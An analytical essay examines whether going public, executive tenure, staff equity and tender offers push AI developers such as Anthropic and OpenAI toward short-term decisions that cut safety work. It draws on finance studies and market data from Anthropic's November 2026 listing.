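Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, six days before the end of the quarter and a month before its results, but published the model card late. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a public commitment on safety testing. Because the model was experimental, its release could have added almost nothing to that quarter's revenue, but it could have given executives something to announce to analysts in April. Comparing release dates with the dates of earnings calls, as well as with the ends of quarters,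 is therefore a better way to look for quarterly pressure at AI companies.

Investors sometimes punish companies for failures in a model's behaviour. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it had produced historically absurd images, such as racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Alphabet's shares fell more than 4 per cent the following Monday. Such losses give managers a reason to test for embarrassing mistakes that the public would notice within days, a kind of safety work that even a short-sighted owner would fund.

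In September 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If the account is right, a large listed company gave up some sales or ground to rivals for safety. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful. He did not say how much the delay cost. Meta would also have had commercial reasons to delay if the model had a security flaw that attackers could have used immediately. Because Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, other listed companies might not have done the same.

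### Innovation after going public

The best study of how going public affects companies' long-term work is Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). Companies that list differ from those that stay private, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Bernstein instead studied about 1,800 companies that filed to go public in the United States between 1985 and 2003, and compared those that completed the listing with those that withdrew.

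Even this comparison could mislead, because a company might withdraw after discovering that its research was failing. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing. A fall in the index makes withdrawal more likely, but it should otherwise have little effect on the quality of a company's research over the next five years.

Companies that went public produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but later patents cited theirs about 40 per cent less often, which suggests that their research became less original. Some of their best inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies also hired new inventors and bought patents from outside. Counting patents alone would have missed the change, and counting a developer's safety papers could miss a similar decline.

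Short-termism is one explanation for the 40 per cent fall in citations, since managers who fear for their jobs may prefer low-risk projects. Bernstein found a smaller decline where the chief executive also chaired the board and so was harder to remove. But some inventors probably left because the listing had made them rich, and companies that have just raised money may sensibly choose to buy inventions rather than make them. The fall in citations also cannot be converted into a fall in safety spending, which Bernstein did not study.

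### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for a total of $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). The widely reported figure of $81.3 billion excludes extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

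Published valuations differ mainly in which shares they include. A fully diluted value includes shares that staff and others may receive later, while the ordinary market value includes only existing shares. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion fully diluted and $1.27 trillion on existing shares, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The $2 trillion in many headlines was the fully diluted value at the opening price of $111.50.

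Buyers at these prices expect a lot of growth. Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 145 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, when revenue reached $16.96 billion. Anthropic's revised prospectus showed an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

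More than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If customers continue to prefer the newest models, delaying a new model by a few months for safety reasons would show in the company's sales within one or two quarterly reports.

Anthropic told investors to expect decisions that might disappoint them. It stated on the opening pages of its prospectus that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The company warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained rivals. Its founders asked buyers not to treat the shares as a simple investment, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.

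The prospectus also warns of pressure in the opposite direction. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported the warning that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. The company said competition might pull it away from its mission. It also gave no assurance that it would achieve its stated purpose of benefiting humanity, as columnist Michael Hiltzik noted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

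These statements help Anthropic if it later delays a model and a shareholder claims to have been misled, but they do not oblige it to delay anything. They may also have discouraged impatient investors from buying, which would leave the company with more patient shareholders. That effect will weaken as index funds buy in, because they hold whatever is in the index, regardless of the prospectus.

On listing day, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, and said Anthropic would not give in to business pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He argued that the money put the company in a stronger position to do the right thing. This is plausible, since a company with a large cash reserve does not need to sell shares soon, and ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders. But Anthropic still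 pays its staff in shares and may one day need to sell more, so a low share price would hurt it even if nobody could vote Amodei out.

The columnist Parmy Olson doubts that Anthropic's mission will protect the company. In Bloomberg, as quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, she compared it with Facebook, which listed in 2012 and kept talking about connecting people while it introduced harmful ways of keeping them on the site. Mark Zuckerberg had voting control at the time, so outside shareholders could not have forced him to make those changes.

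### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares in its June listing at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, and the underwriters' options raised the total to $85.7 billion. Its results combine xAI's with those of its rocket and satellite internet businesses, so a change in its share price is weak evidence of how investors see xAI's safety work. SpaceX also earns money from its computing deal with Anthropic, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 according to the public prospectus, so a long pause in training at Anthropic could reduce SpaceX's revenue.

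OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but has postponed it until 2027, partly to see how investors receive Anthropic. Sam Altman called going public in 2026 "ill-advised". For a while, then, one of the two leading independent developers will be listed and the other private. This slightly resembles Bernstein's comparison, but a difference in their safety spending in 2027 would be much weaker evidence about the effect of listing, because OpenAI chose to wait and the two companies already differed in their finances, governance and recent safety incidents.

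### Share prices after safety news

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training of its next model, which was the first clear test of how its shareholders react to a safety decision. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* reported that the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, to $106.45. An earlier MarketBeat alert, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, listed the delay among the day's news when the price was $98.85, so the shares kept rising after at least some investors knew about it.

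Investors did not necessarily welcome the delay. An analyst had published a high estimate of Anthropic's revenue, and funds were preparing to buy the shares because MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding them to its global indexes. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, so part of the news was old. Of the two automated alerts, one labelled the delay negative and the other neutral.

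Anthropic's shares have mostly moved with the rest of the industry. On 24 November they fell about 9 per cent, to below the offer price, while the computing companies CoreWeave and Nebius fell 8 per cent (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). By the afternoon of 2 December Anthropic had risen 34 per cent in a week to $109.92, and CoreWeave and Nebius had gained 23 and 18 per cent (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*).

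Movements of this size hide the effect of safety news. Suppose the shares typically move 8 per cent in a day for unrelated reasons, and a safety pause lowers the company's value by 3 per cent. Averaging over several pauses reduces this noise to 8 per cent divided by the square root of their number. An analyst would need about 28 pauses for the effect to be twice as large as the noise.

The effect is even harder to see in listed companies that own part of a developer. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025, and later funding rounds reduced that share. If a training pause cut OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by 5 per cent, a shareholder with a quarter of the company would lose about $11 billion. For a shareholder worth $3 trillion, that is less than 0.4 per cent of its value, well within an ordinary day's share price movement.

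### What to watch in the first quarterly reports

Even a clear price reaction would show only what investors want, and Anthropic's managers might ignore it. A change in safety spending would take longer to appear, because the company set its current budgets and decided on the pre-training delay before or just after it listed. Bernstein followed companies for five years. Anthropic's first results as a listed company should come in early 2027, and several details will be worth recording from the start:

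- **Guidance.** A revenue forecast for the next quarter would give managers a target that a delay could make them miss. A promised release date would be worse, since a safety team would then have to argue against a public commitment.
- **The profit figure analysts use.** MarketBeat listed earnings of $1.45 a share for a quarter in which the prospectus showed a net loss of $23.29 billion. If investors settle on a measure of operating profit, cutting researchers will improve it at once.
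- **Safety figures.** If Anthropic repeats its July measurement on the same definition, investors will see whether the safety share of its research computing has fallen since the listing.
- **Release dates.** If models repeatedly appear just before earnings calls and their safety documents just after, quarterly pressure becomes a more likely explanation than it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- **The next delay.** If Amodei extends the pause in pre-training beyond January and lowers the company's forecast for 2027 as a result, he will have accepted a visible cost in front of shareholders who can sell.

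Anthropic's staff and early investors have agreed not to sell most of their shares for a period after the listing, and the research firm PitchBook expects the company to allow those sales in stages around its first results. Many people inside Anthropic will therefore have a personal interest in the share price while its managers decide what to tell the market about the next model.

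## Executive tenure, staff equity and tender offers

The time horizons of executives and employees depend on when they expect to leave and when they can sell their shares, and these dates can be years apart. A chief executive who retires next year but cannot sell her shares until 2032 still loses money if the company neglects a danger that appears in 2030. One who plans to stay for twenty years but will sell most of his shares this spring has a strong interest in the share price then.

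### Chief executives close to leaving

*Executive incentives and the horizon problem* (Dechow and Sloan, 1991) found that chief executives in research-heavy industries spent less on R&D in their final years in office. The cuts were smaller where the chief executive owned more shares, which fits the idea that executives with a stake in the company care how it does after they leave. Poor company performance did not seem to explain the cuts.

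Later researchers have challenged this result. Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy reported in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* that spending on R&D and advertising tended to be largest in a chief executive's final years, though they had expected to find the same cuts. Murphy and Zimmerman argued in 1993 that any decline came from the poor results that often precede a departure. In a 2011 study, Cazier found no cuts before retirement.

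Boards may also prevent cuts to R&D. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* cites evidence from Cheng (2004) that pay committees discourage such cuts by adjusting a chief executive's pay as retirement approaches. Committees can do this because companies report R&D spending in their accounts. AI developers do not report safety spending, so a committee would need its own figures to notice a cut.

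Deferring pay does not always prevent short-termism. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* models a manager whose incentives vest at an increasing rate. This makes pay very sensitive to short-term performance near the end of the manager's tenure, so the manager manipulates results more in those years.

All seven of Anthropic's founders remain five years after they started the company, and Dario Amodei is 43, so retirement is not an obvious concern there. At OpenAI, only three of the original eleven founders remained at the end of 2024. Researchers move more often. The venture firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's staff stayed for at least two years, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta.

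Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), so at least 82 per cent of its staff had been there for less than two years. They may intend to stay much longer, but a researcher who expects to leave soon has reason to prefer projects that produce a publishable result before then. Unlike a retiring chief executive, though, a researcher who joins a rival keeps their reputation and may keep working on the same problem.

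### Quarters when shares vest

The evidence on share sales is stronger than the evidence on tenure. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) measures how much of a chief executive's stock and options vested in each quarter. Boards had usually set the vesting dates several years earlier, so the dates should have little to do with a company's current investment opportunities. Share sales would be a worse measure, because a chief executive who expects bad news might both sell shares and cut investment.

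When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher (a typical variation in the sample), growth in R&D and capital spending was lower by 0.2 per cent of the company's assets a year, or 11 per cent of average investment. At a company with $10 billion of assets, that would be $20 million a year.

Companies were also more likely in these quarters to issue optimistic earnings guidance and to narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Chief executives sold the most stock just after the guidance, probably because companies tend to let insiders trade then.

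Edmans and colleagues tested two other explanations. Boards might have scheduled vesting for quarters when they expected few good investments, but the results held when the researchers left out shares granted in the previous two years. Chief executives might also have been cutting waste, as in Terry's model, where pressure restrains managers who overspend. In that case other costs should have fallen too, and they did not. These tests are indirect, because the researchers could see how much companies invested but not whether the projects they gave up were worthwhile.

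Chief executives stood to gain little money by cutting investment. The same rise in vesting equity increased their share sales by only $140,000 in the quarter. If the cuts raised the share price by 5 per cent, the executives would have made an extra $7,000 on those sales, which seems a weak reason to cut millions from investment.

A change in accounting rules produced a similar result. According to *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, a rule adopted in 2004 would have made companies record a cost for unvested options, and 723 companies avoided it by letting their chief executives' options vest early. This reduced the chief executives' incentives from unvested equity by 78 per cent. Edmans and colleagues report that investment then fell. The companies chose to let the options vest early, but they did so to avoid the accounting charge, not because they lacked projects to invest in.

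### Tender offers at OpenAI and Anthropic

At a private company, employees usually cannot sell their shares when they vest. They have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale at a set price. They might therefore be tempted to hurry a product out before the next tender, or before the funding round that sets its price.

| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | OpenAI | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank |
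| 2025 | Anthropic | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion | Anthropic |
| By August 2025 | OpenAI | $1 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | $4.66 billion | $350 billion ($25.91 a share) | Outside investors |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |

The OpenAI figures for 2024 and 2026 come from *OpenAI-Aktie*, a report on the German site finanzen.net. Fortune (2025) described SoftBank's $1 billion purchase as a separate deal from the October sale.

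Both 2026 sales used the share price from the latest funding round. Nobody could have raised that price by rushing out a product in the weeks before either tender, so any pressure would have come before the round. In the October 2025 sale, by contrast, buyers valued OpenAI at two-thirds more than investors had in March.

More than 600 people sold shares in OpenAI's $6.6 billion share sale, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. OpenAI had raised the limit from $10 million at investors' request. Staff sold only 64 per cent of the $10.3 billion of stock that OpenAI had made available, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025) says that they saw this as a sign of confidence in the company.

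Employees who waited to sell have done well so far. Anthropic listed at $83 a share, more than three times the price in its April 2026 tender seven months earlier. Employees who expect similar growth have a good reason to keep their shares, even if they are free to sell.

Tender offers may also encourage staff to stay longer. A researcher who can sell shares without leaving has less reason to join a rival. Meta was offering some researchers pay packages of more than $100 million in 2025, and Fortune (2025) suggested that OpenAI's October share sale could help it keep its staff.

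### Shorter waits for new employees

Shares at American start-ups typically vest over four years, with nothing vesting in the first. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had abolished this initial wait, after cutting it from twelve months to six in April. The change was meant to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before they had earned any shares. It also lets employees who leave after a few months keep some shares.

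Anthropic has shortened the time employees must work there before they can sell shares. Its 2025 buyback was open to employees with two years' service, who could each sell up to 20 per cent of their shares, up to a maximum of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The 2026 tender required only one year, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*.

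### What a delay costs an employee

An invented example shows how much these rules can matter. An employee's shares will be worth $1 million at a tender in three months if the company releases its new model on time. If the company tests the model for six more months, buyers at the tender will pay 20 per cent less because the model will still be unproven. The price will recover after the release, except for a permanent loss of 2 per cent from missed sales.

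The extra testing also reduces the chance of a serious accident over the next five years by 5 percentage points. Such an accident would cost someone who still held all the shares $600,000. All amounts are present values.

| | Sells everything at the tender | Sells 20 per cent, holds the rest for five years | Holds everything for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tender price | –$200,000 | –$40,000 | – |
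| Missed sales | – | –$16,000 | –$20,000 |
| Lower risk of an accident | – | +$24,000 | +$30,000 |
| Total | –$200,000 | –$32,000 | +$10,000 |

The delay itself costs the employee who sells at once ten times as much as the one who has to wait. After counting the lower risk of an accident, the long-term holder gains from it. (For longer holding periods as a remedy, see the section on patient capital and long-horizon incentives.)

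The $200,000 loss falls only on someone who has to sell at that tender, perhaps to buy a house. OpenAI's last three tenders were 10 or 11 months apart, and an employee who could wait for the next one would avoid most of the loss.

Most employees do not choose release dates, but together they can pressure those who do. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and the sale went ahead after he did. The sale was probably only part of the reason for their threat, since the board had barely explained its decision and many staff were loyal to Altman.

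### Sales after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing replaced occasional tenders with a timetable. The terms vary somewhat between holders, but the main ones are as follows.

| Holders | Earliest date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | First day of trading, 19 November 2026 | 10 per cent of their shares |
| Staff | After the 2026 annual results | A further 35 per cent |
| Founders | In the listing itself | About $280 million each |
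| Founders | After the first-quarter results, or mid-May 2027 if earlier | Up to 29 per cent of their remaining shares |
| Founders | After the third-quarter results, or mid-November 2027 if earlier | The rest |

Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the founders' dates, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026) gives the amount each founder sold. Dario Amodei's $280 million sale was about 1 per cent of his fortune, which Forbes put at $22.7 billion on the day of the listing. He and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had already sold shares in the April tender, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026).

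On many of these dates, staff and founders will be able to sell shares two trading days after Anthropic reports its results. Chief executives in the vesting study sold at a similar point. The next release could come soon after Amodei decides in January whether to extend the delay in pre-training. If he extends it and the shares fall, thousands of employees will get less for the 35 per cent they can sell.

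After these first two opportunities, most staff will have to use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. A wealth adviser to Anthropic employees said this could let executives speak more openly with staff about sensitive matters. Executives could, for example, tell researchers about a failed safety test without worrying that the researchers would rush to sell. But a 60-day wait does little to lengthen employees' horizons, because they still want a high share price on the date they plan to sell.

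Directors could also check whether managers postpone more safety work before a large release of shares. Anthropic set the release dates before it listed, so the safety projects that come up in 2027 cannot have influenced them. But the releases come close to the quarterly results, so it would be hard to tell whether managers postponed work for personal gain or because of earnings pressure.

### Leaving and speaking out

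Wealth can make employees more willing to object, because an engineer who no longer needs the job can refuse to approve a hurried test. The sellers in OpenAI's October 2025 sale received up to $11 million each on average, and nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week. The same wealth may also lead a company's most experienced safety researchers to leave, as Bernstein found with inventors after a listing.

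Unvested shares discourage employees from resigning, because those who leave normally lose them. NDTV reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 before his equity had vested. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Dario Amodei responded with his essay calling for a slower pace. This one case doesn't show how many others stay and keep quiet until their shares vest.

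Departing OpenAI employees used to risk losing their vested equity unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company, a practice the news site Vox revealed in May 2024. The company could also exclude them from tender offers, which would have left them with shares they could not sell. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost his family about 85 per cent of its net worth.

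Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms that month and released most former employees from the agreements. While the terms were in force, the staff who knew most about OpenAI's safety work had a strong financial reason not to discuss it in public.

### Equity promised to charity

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares in the company to philanthropy. IBTimes UK notes that the prospectus calls the pledges voluntary and revocable.

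Suppose a safety delay lowers the value of a founder's $20 billion stake by 10 per cent, or $2 billion. If the founder has pledged 80 per cent of the stake to charity, the charities bear $1.6 billion of that loss and the founder bears $400 million. The pledge therefore gives a founder who cares mainly about personal wealth much less reason to resist the delay, but it makes no difference to one who cares just as much about the charities. If the donated money would pay for AI safety research elsewhere, the founder might even see a high share price as a way of making AI safer.

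The effect on horizons is just as uncertain. A founder who thinks the dangers of AI are close may want to sell shares early so that charities can spend the money in time, while one who expects the shares to keep rising may hold them and give more later.

Many employees have made similar choices, and Anthropic matches their donations. For those hired under offers made since May 2024, it donates one non-voting share for each vested share they give. According to Protos, it recorded a cost of $2 billion for matching the donations staff made in August 2026 alone. Shares an employee has already donated no longer affect that employee's wealth, whereas a founder can still withdraw a pledge. A director assessing the founders' incentives should therefore ask how many shares they have transferred.

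## Whether high valuations show that investors are patient

Kaplan argued from high valuations that American companies in general are not short-termist, and his reasoning seems even stronger for AI developers. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares at the listing price in November 2026 valued the company at more than $1 trillion, although it had just reported a quarterly operating loss. They must have been paying for distant profits. Investors willing to wait a decade for those profits should want the company to survive that long, so they should support the safety work that protects it.

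Anthropic's net loss of about $81 billion in the first half of 2026 is misleading, and the argument does not depend on it. According to The Irish Times, more than $72 billion of the loss came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares, so the loss was large because the company had become more valuable. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow for the same period at positive $3.9 billion, but a profit of that size would not justify a price of $1 trillion either.

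### How much owners should pay to avoid ruin

Suppose investors require a return of 12 per cent a year from a company that will pay them nothing for five years. In year six it will pay out an amount of cash C, which then grows by 4 per cent a year. The price today is

P = C ÷ (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ 1.12^5

Dividing by 0.08 gives the value of all the payments at the end of year five, and dividing by 1.12^5 converts that to its value today. For a price of $1,000 billion, C has to be about $141 billion, more than twice Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Cash received after year ten accounts for 69 per cent of the price, and cash received after year twenty accounts for a third.

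A yearly risk that the shares become worthless works much like a higher discount rate. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, investors need a return of about 13 per cent instead of 12, and the price falls to about $850 billion. Owners who believe in the $141 billion should therefore pay up to $150 billion to remove the risk. Reducing the risk by a hundredth would be worth about $1.3 billion, more than three times the estimated cost of Anthropic's safety computing in the first half of 2026.

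The result does not require especially patient investors. If they wanted a 20 per cent return and still paid $1,000 billion, a 1 per cent yearly risk of ruin would cost them about $100 billion. But the calculation assumes that investors plan to collect the cash themselves and believe the risk exists.

### Buying shares to resell them

Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong (2006), in *Executive Compensation and Short-Termist Behaviour in Speculative Markets*, show how a company's shares can trade for more than anyone thinks the company is worth. In their model, investors disagree about the company, and the share price includes the value of being able to sell later to someone too optimistic.

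For example, suppose two groups of investors both value a company at $1,000 billion. After next year's news, one group will value it at $1,200 billion and the other at $800 billion, and each group is equally likely to be the optimistic one. A buyer who could never sell would pay $1,000 billion today. The chance to resell raises that to $1,200 billion, ignoring discounting, because the buyer knows that somebody will value the company at that much next year.

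Pessimists could lower the price by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The theory applies when short selling is limited. Anthropic's offering was only about 8.4 per cent of the company, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so pessimists may have found few shares to borrow.

Investors who plan to resell their shares can still care about distant risks if the next buyer will pay more for a safer company. Disagreement about the risk weakens this incentive. Suppose half of investors think the company has a 1 per cent yearly risk of ruin and value it at $850 billion, while the rest see no risk and value it at $1,000 billion. If the second group has enough money to buy all the shares on sale, it sets the price. A safety measure that removed the risk would add nothing to that price, because these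 buyers already see no risk. A worried owner would do better to sell to them than to pay for the measure.

Bolton and colleagues also find that owners may deliberately reward managers for raising the share price in the short term, at the expense of the company's long-run value. The current owners gain by selling their shares to later buyers, who lose. *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets* tested this using a US rule change that removed limits on short selling. As the theory predicts, companies then gave their chief executives weaker short-term incentives. The test concerns pay, so it does not show that the chance to resell shares makes companies neglect safety.

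This part of the theory fits Anthropic less well. Going by figures in Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Cut Its IPO Target by Hundreds of Billions*, its founders control most of the votes, and each sold less than 2 per cent of their shares in the listing, keeping a stake worth around $18 billion. They had little reason to raise the share price at the expense of later years. The theory is more worrying for a developer whose controlling owners plan to sell soon.

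### Patient owners who prefer risk

The $150 billion in the example leaves out harm to other people, and even investors who will hold their shares for thirty years may ignore that harm.

The price is also poor evidence of what investors think about the worst disasters. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". If such a disaster destroyed every other investment too, investors could not protect themselves by buying other shares. The risk would therefore do little to lower Anthropic's share price relative to other companies', however likely investors thought the disaster was.

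Limited liability can make risk attractive even to patient owners. Suppose a developer is worth $1,000 billion if it proceeds carefully. A faster plan has a 90 per cent chance of making it worth $1,300 billion and a 10 per cent chance of an accident that wipes out the owners and costs other people $3,000 billion. On average, the faster plan is worth $1,170 billion to the owners, which is $170 billion more than the careful one, and costs other people $300 billion. Even owners with a discount rate of zero would choose it.

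A high valuation offers some protection, because the owners have a lot to lose. They would reject the faster plan if success raised the company's value by less than about 11 per cent. Owners of a company close to bankruptcy might accept much worse odds.

A frontier developer's plan for earning distant profits may also create the danger. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus makes using AI to build better AI the core of its business plan and claims that the company will lose to rivals without it. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the prospectus also warns that this could make capabilities advance faster than safety measures. Investors who bought the shares for profits in the 2030s may want the company to follow that plan as fast as possible.

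### What investors reacted to before the listing

In mid-October 2026 some investors cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, just after the company told them that its revenue growth had slowed, according to The Business Times' *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown*. Estimates dropped again, to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, after the Nasdaq Composite index fell more than 5 per cent in a day, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO valuation*.

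Patient investors might have reacted just as strongly, so these cuts don't establish short-termism. Prices that depend on distant earnings are very sensitive to small changes in assumptions. In the example above, raising the required return by less than 2 percentage points lowers the price by a quarter.

The kind of news that disappointed investors is better evidence of how patient they are. At the October meeting Anthropic also reported an adjusted profit, which did not prevent the first cut. In early November it disclosed an operating loss for the quarter, but two weeks later it sold its shares above the original price range. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, even called the second-quarter operating profit a mistake, because the company had meant to grow faster. These investors seem patient about profit but much less so about growth. They might therefore accept the cost of more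 safety researchers but object to a delay.

Some comments from people in finance suggest an interest in resale. In Gestión's *Dos temores decidirán el destino de la gigantesca salida a bolsa*, a columnist asked a veteran financier how a company with Anthropic's losses could be worth $1.75 trillion. The financier replied that all that mattered was whether the market would accept the price. He predicted that most fund managers would buy a small stake at any price so as not to miss out. This is one anonymous person's guess about other people's motives, though, and a manager who fears missing out may still hold the shares for years.

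Analysts' estimates also differ widely. Morningstar put the fair value of a share at $92, while Melius Research set a two-year target of $155, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These figures are not directly comparable, because a target is a forecast of what somebody else will pay in two years. Discounted at 12 per cent a year, $155 is worth about $124 today, still a third more than Morningstar's figure. The resale theory requires disagreement on this scale, but the disagreement does not prove that buyers were counting on resale.

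### Whether a bubble would settle the question

Neil Wilson, a strategist at Saxo Bank, called the listing a test of whether it was "the beginning of the end of the AI bubble", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. But proof that AI shares are overpriced would not show that their owners have short horizons, because patient investors can also be wrong. Someone who mistakenly expects $141 billion of cash in year six, and plans to wait for it, has good reason to want the company to survive. They might even spend too much on safety to protect that cash, unless they also underestimate the dangers.

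The effect of a bubble on safety work depends on why investors are paying high prices. If they are counting on resale, a safety measure with distant benefits is worth only what it adds to the resale price. If they are long-term owners who are too optimistic about AI, longer horizons will not help, but better evidence about the risks might.

### The growth that a high price requires

A company that pays its owners nothing must grow in value by 12 per cent a year to give them a 12 per cent return. If it starts at $1,000 billion, it must be worth $1,762 billion after five years. Doubling the starting price to $2,000 billion also doubles the cash it needs in year six, to $282 billion. Managers who cannot produce that growth safely may be tempted to compromise on safety, especially if they pay their staff in shares.

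Anthropic's founders seem aware of this problem. In the prospectus, they passed on advice from several partners: "Never let your company be worth a dollar more than it is actually worth."

A high price affects safety spending and safety delays differently. Suppose a six-week delay postpones every future payment in the example by six weeks. At a price of $1,000 billion, this costs the owners about $13 billion. The owners break even if the delay permanently lowers the yearly risk of ruin by about 0.08 percentage points. If rivals win customers during the delay, the reduction has to be larger.

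At a price of $2,000 billion, the cost of the delay and the value of each reduction in risk both double, so the delay still has to lower the risk by 0.08 points. A $10 million research project costs the same at any share price, but the survival it protects becomes more valuable as the price rises. A high valuation is therefore a good argument for hiring more safety researchers, but it does little to justify the delay.

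### Telling patient owners from resellers

One way to judge investors' patience is by how long they hold their shares, but the usual measure is easy to misread. Analysts often estimate the average holding period by dividing the number of shares by the number traded in a year. Suppose 100 million Anthropic shares change hands on an average day, or about 25 billion a year. Dividing all 13.4 billion shares by that figure gives an average of about six months. Counting only the roughly 1.4 billion shares that holders were free to sell after the listing gives about three weeks. Neither average shows how much holding periods vary, from funds that never sell to traders who sell the same day.

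MarketWatch reported that 857 million shares changed hands on the first day of trading, equal to about 6 per cent of the company. But most owners were not allowed to sell, so the low percentage does not show that they were patient.

Whether investors sell as these restrictions end will be better evidence of their horizons than the listing price was. Up to 303 million shares become available on 15 December 2026 and up to 303 million more on 5 January, followed by 353 million on 19 January and another 353 million on 2 February. Some investors will sell for other reasons, though. Spark Capital's $75 million investment of 2023 had grown to $7 billion by October, according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic's IPO Stares Down a Wobbly AI Trade*. A venture fund with a gain like that may have to sell because its contract requires it to return the money to its own investors.

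| What to look at | Patient owners | Resellers | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales when restrictions end | Most keep their shares | Many sell at the first chance | Funds must return money; staff need cash |
| Price paid for shares that are hard to resell | Close to the normal price | Much lower | The buyer also does business with the company |
| The investor's own forecast | Most of the return comes from the company's future cash | Most of it comes from selling at a higher price within a year or two | The fund has a fixed end date |
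| Response to safety work with distant benefits | Support if it is worth its cost to the company | Support only if the next buyer will value it | Doubts about whether the work will succeed |

Anthropic's private share sale is some evidence of patience. The technology companies that bought the shares paid the full listing price even though they could not freely resell them at once, as Financial Express explained. But several of the buyers also supply Anthropic and may have wanted its business. The shares have no votes, but according to Anthropic they generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the lack of votes would have done little to deter buyers who planned to resell.

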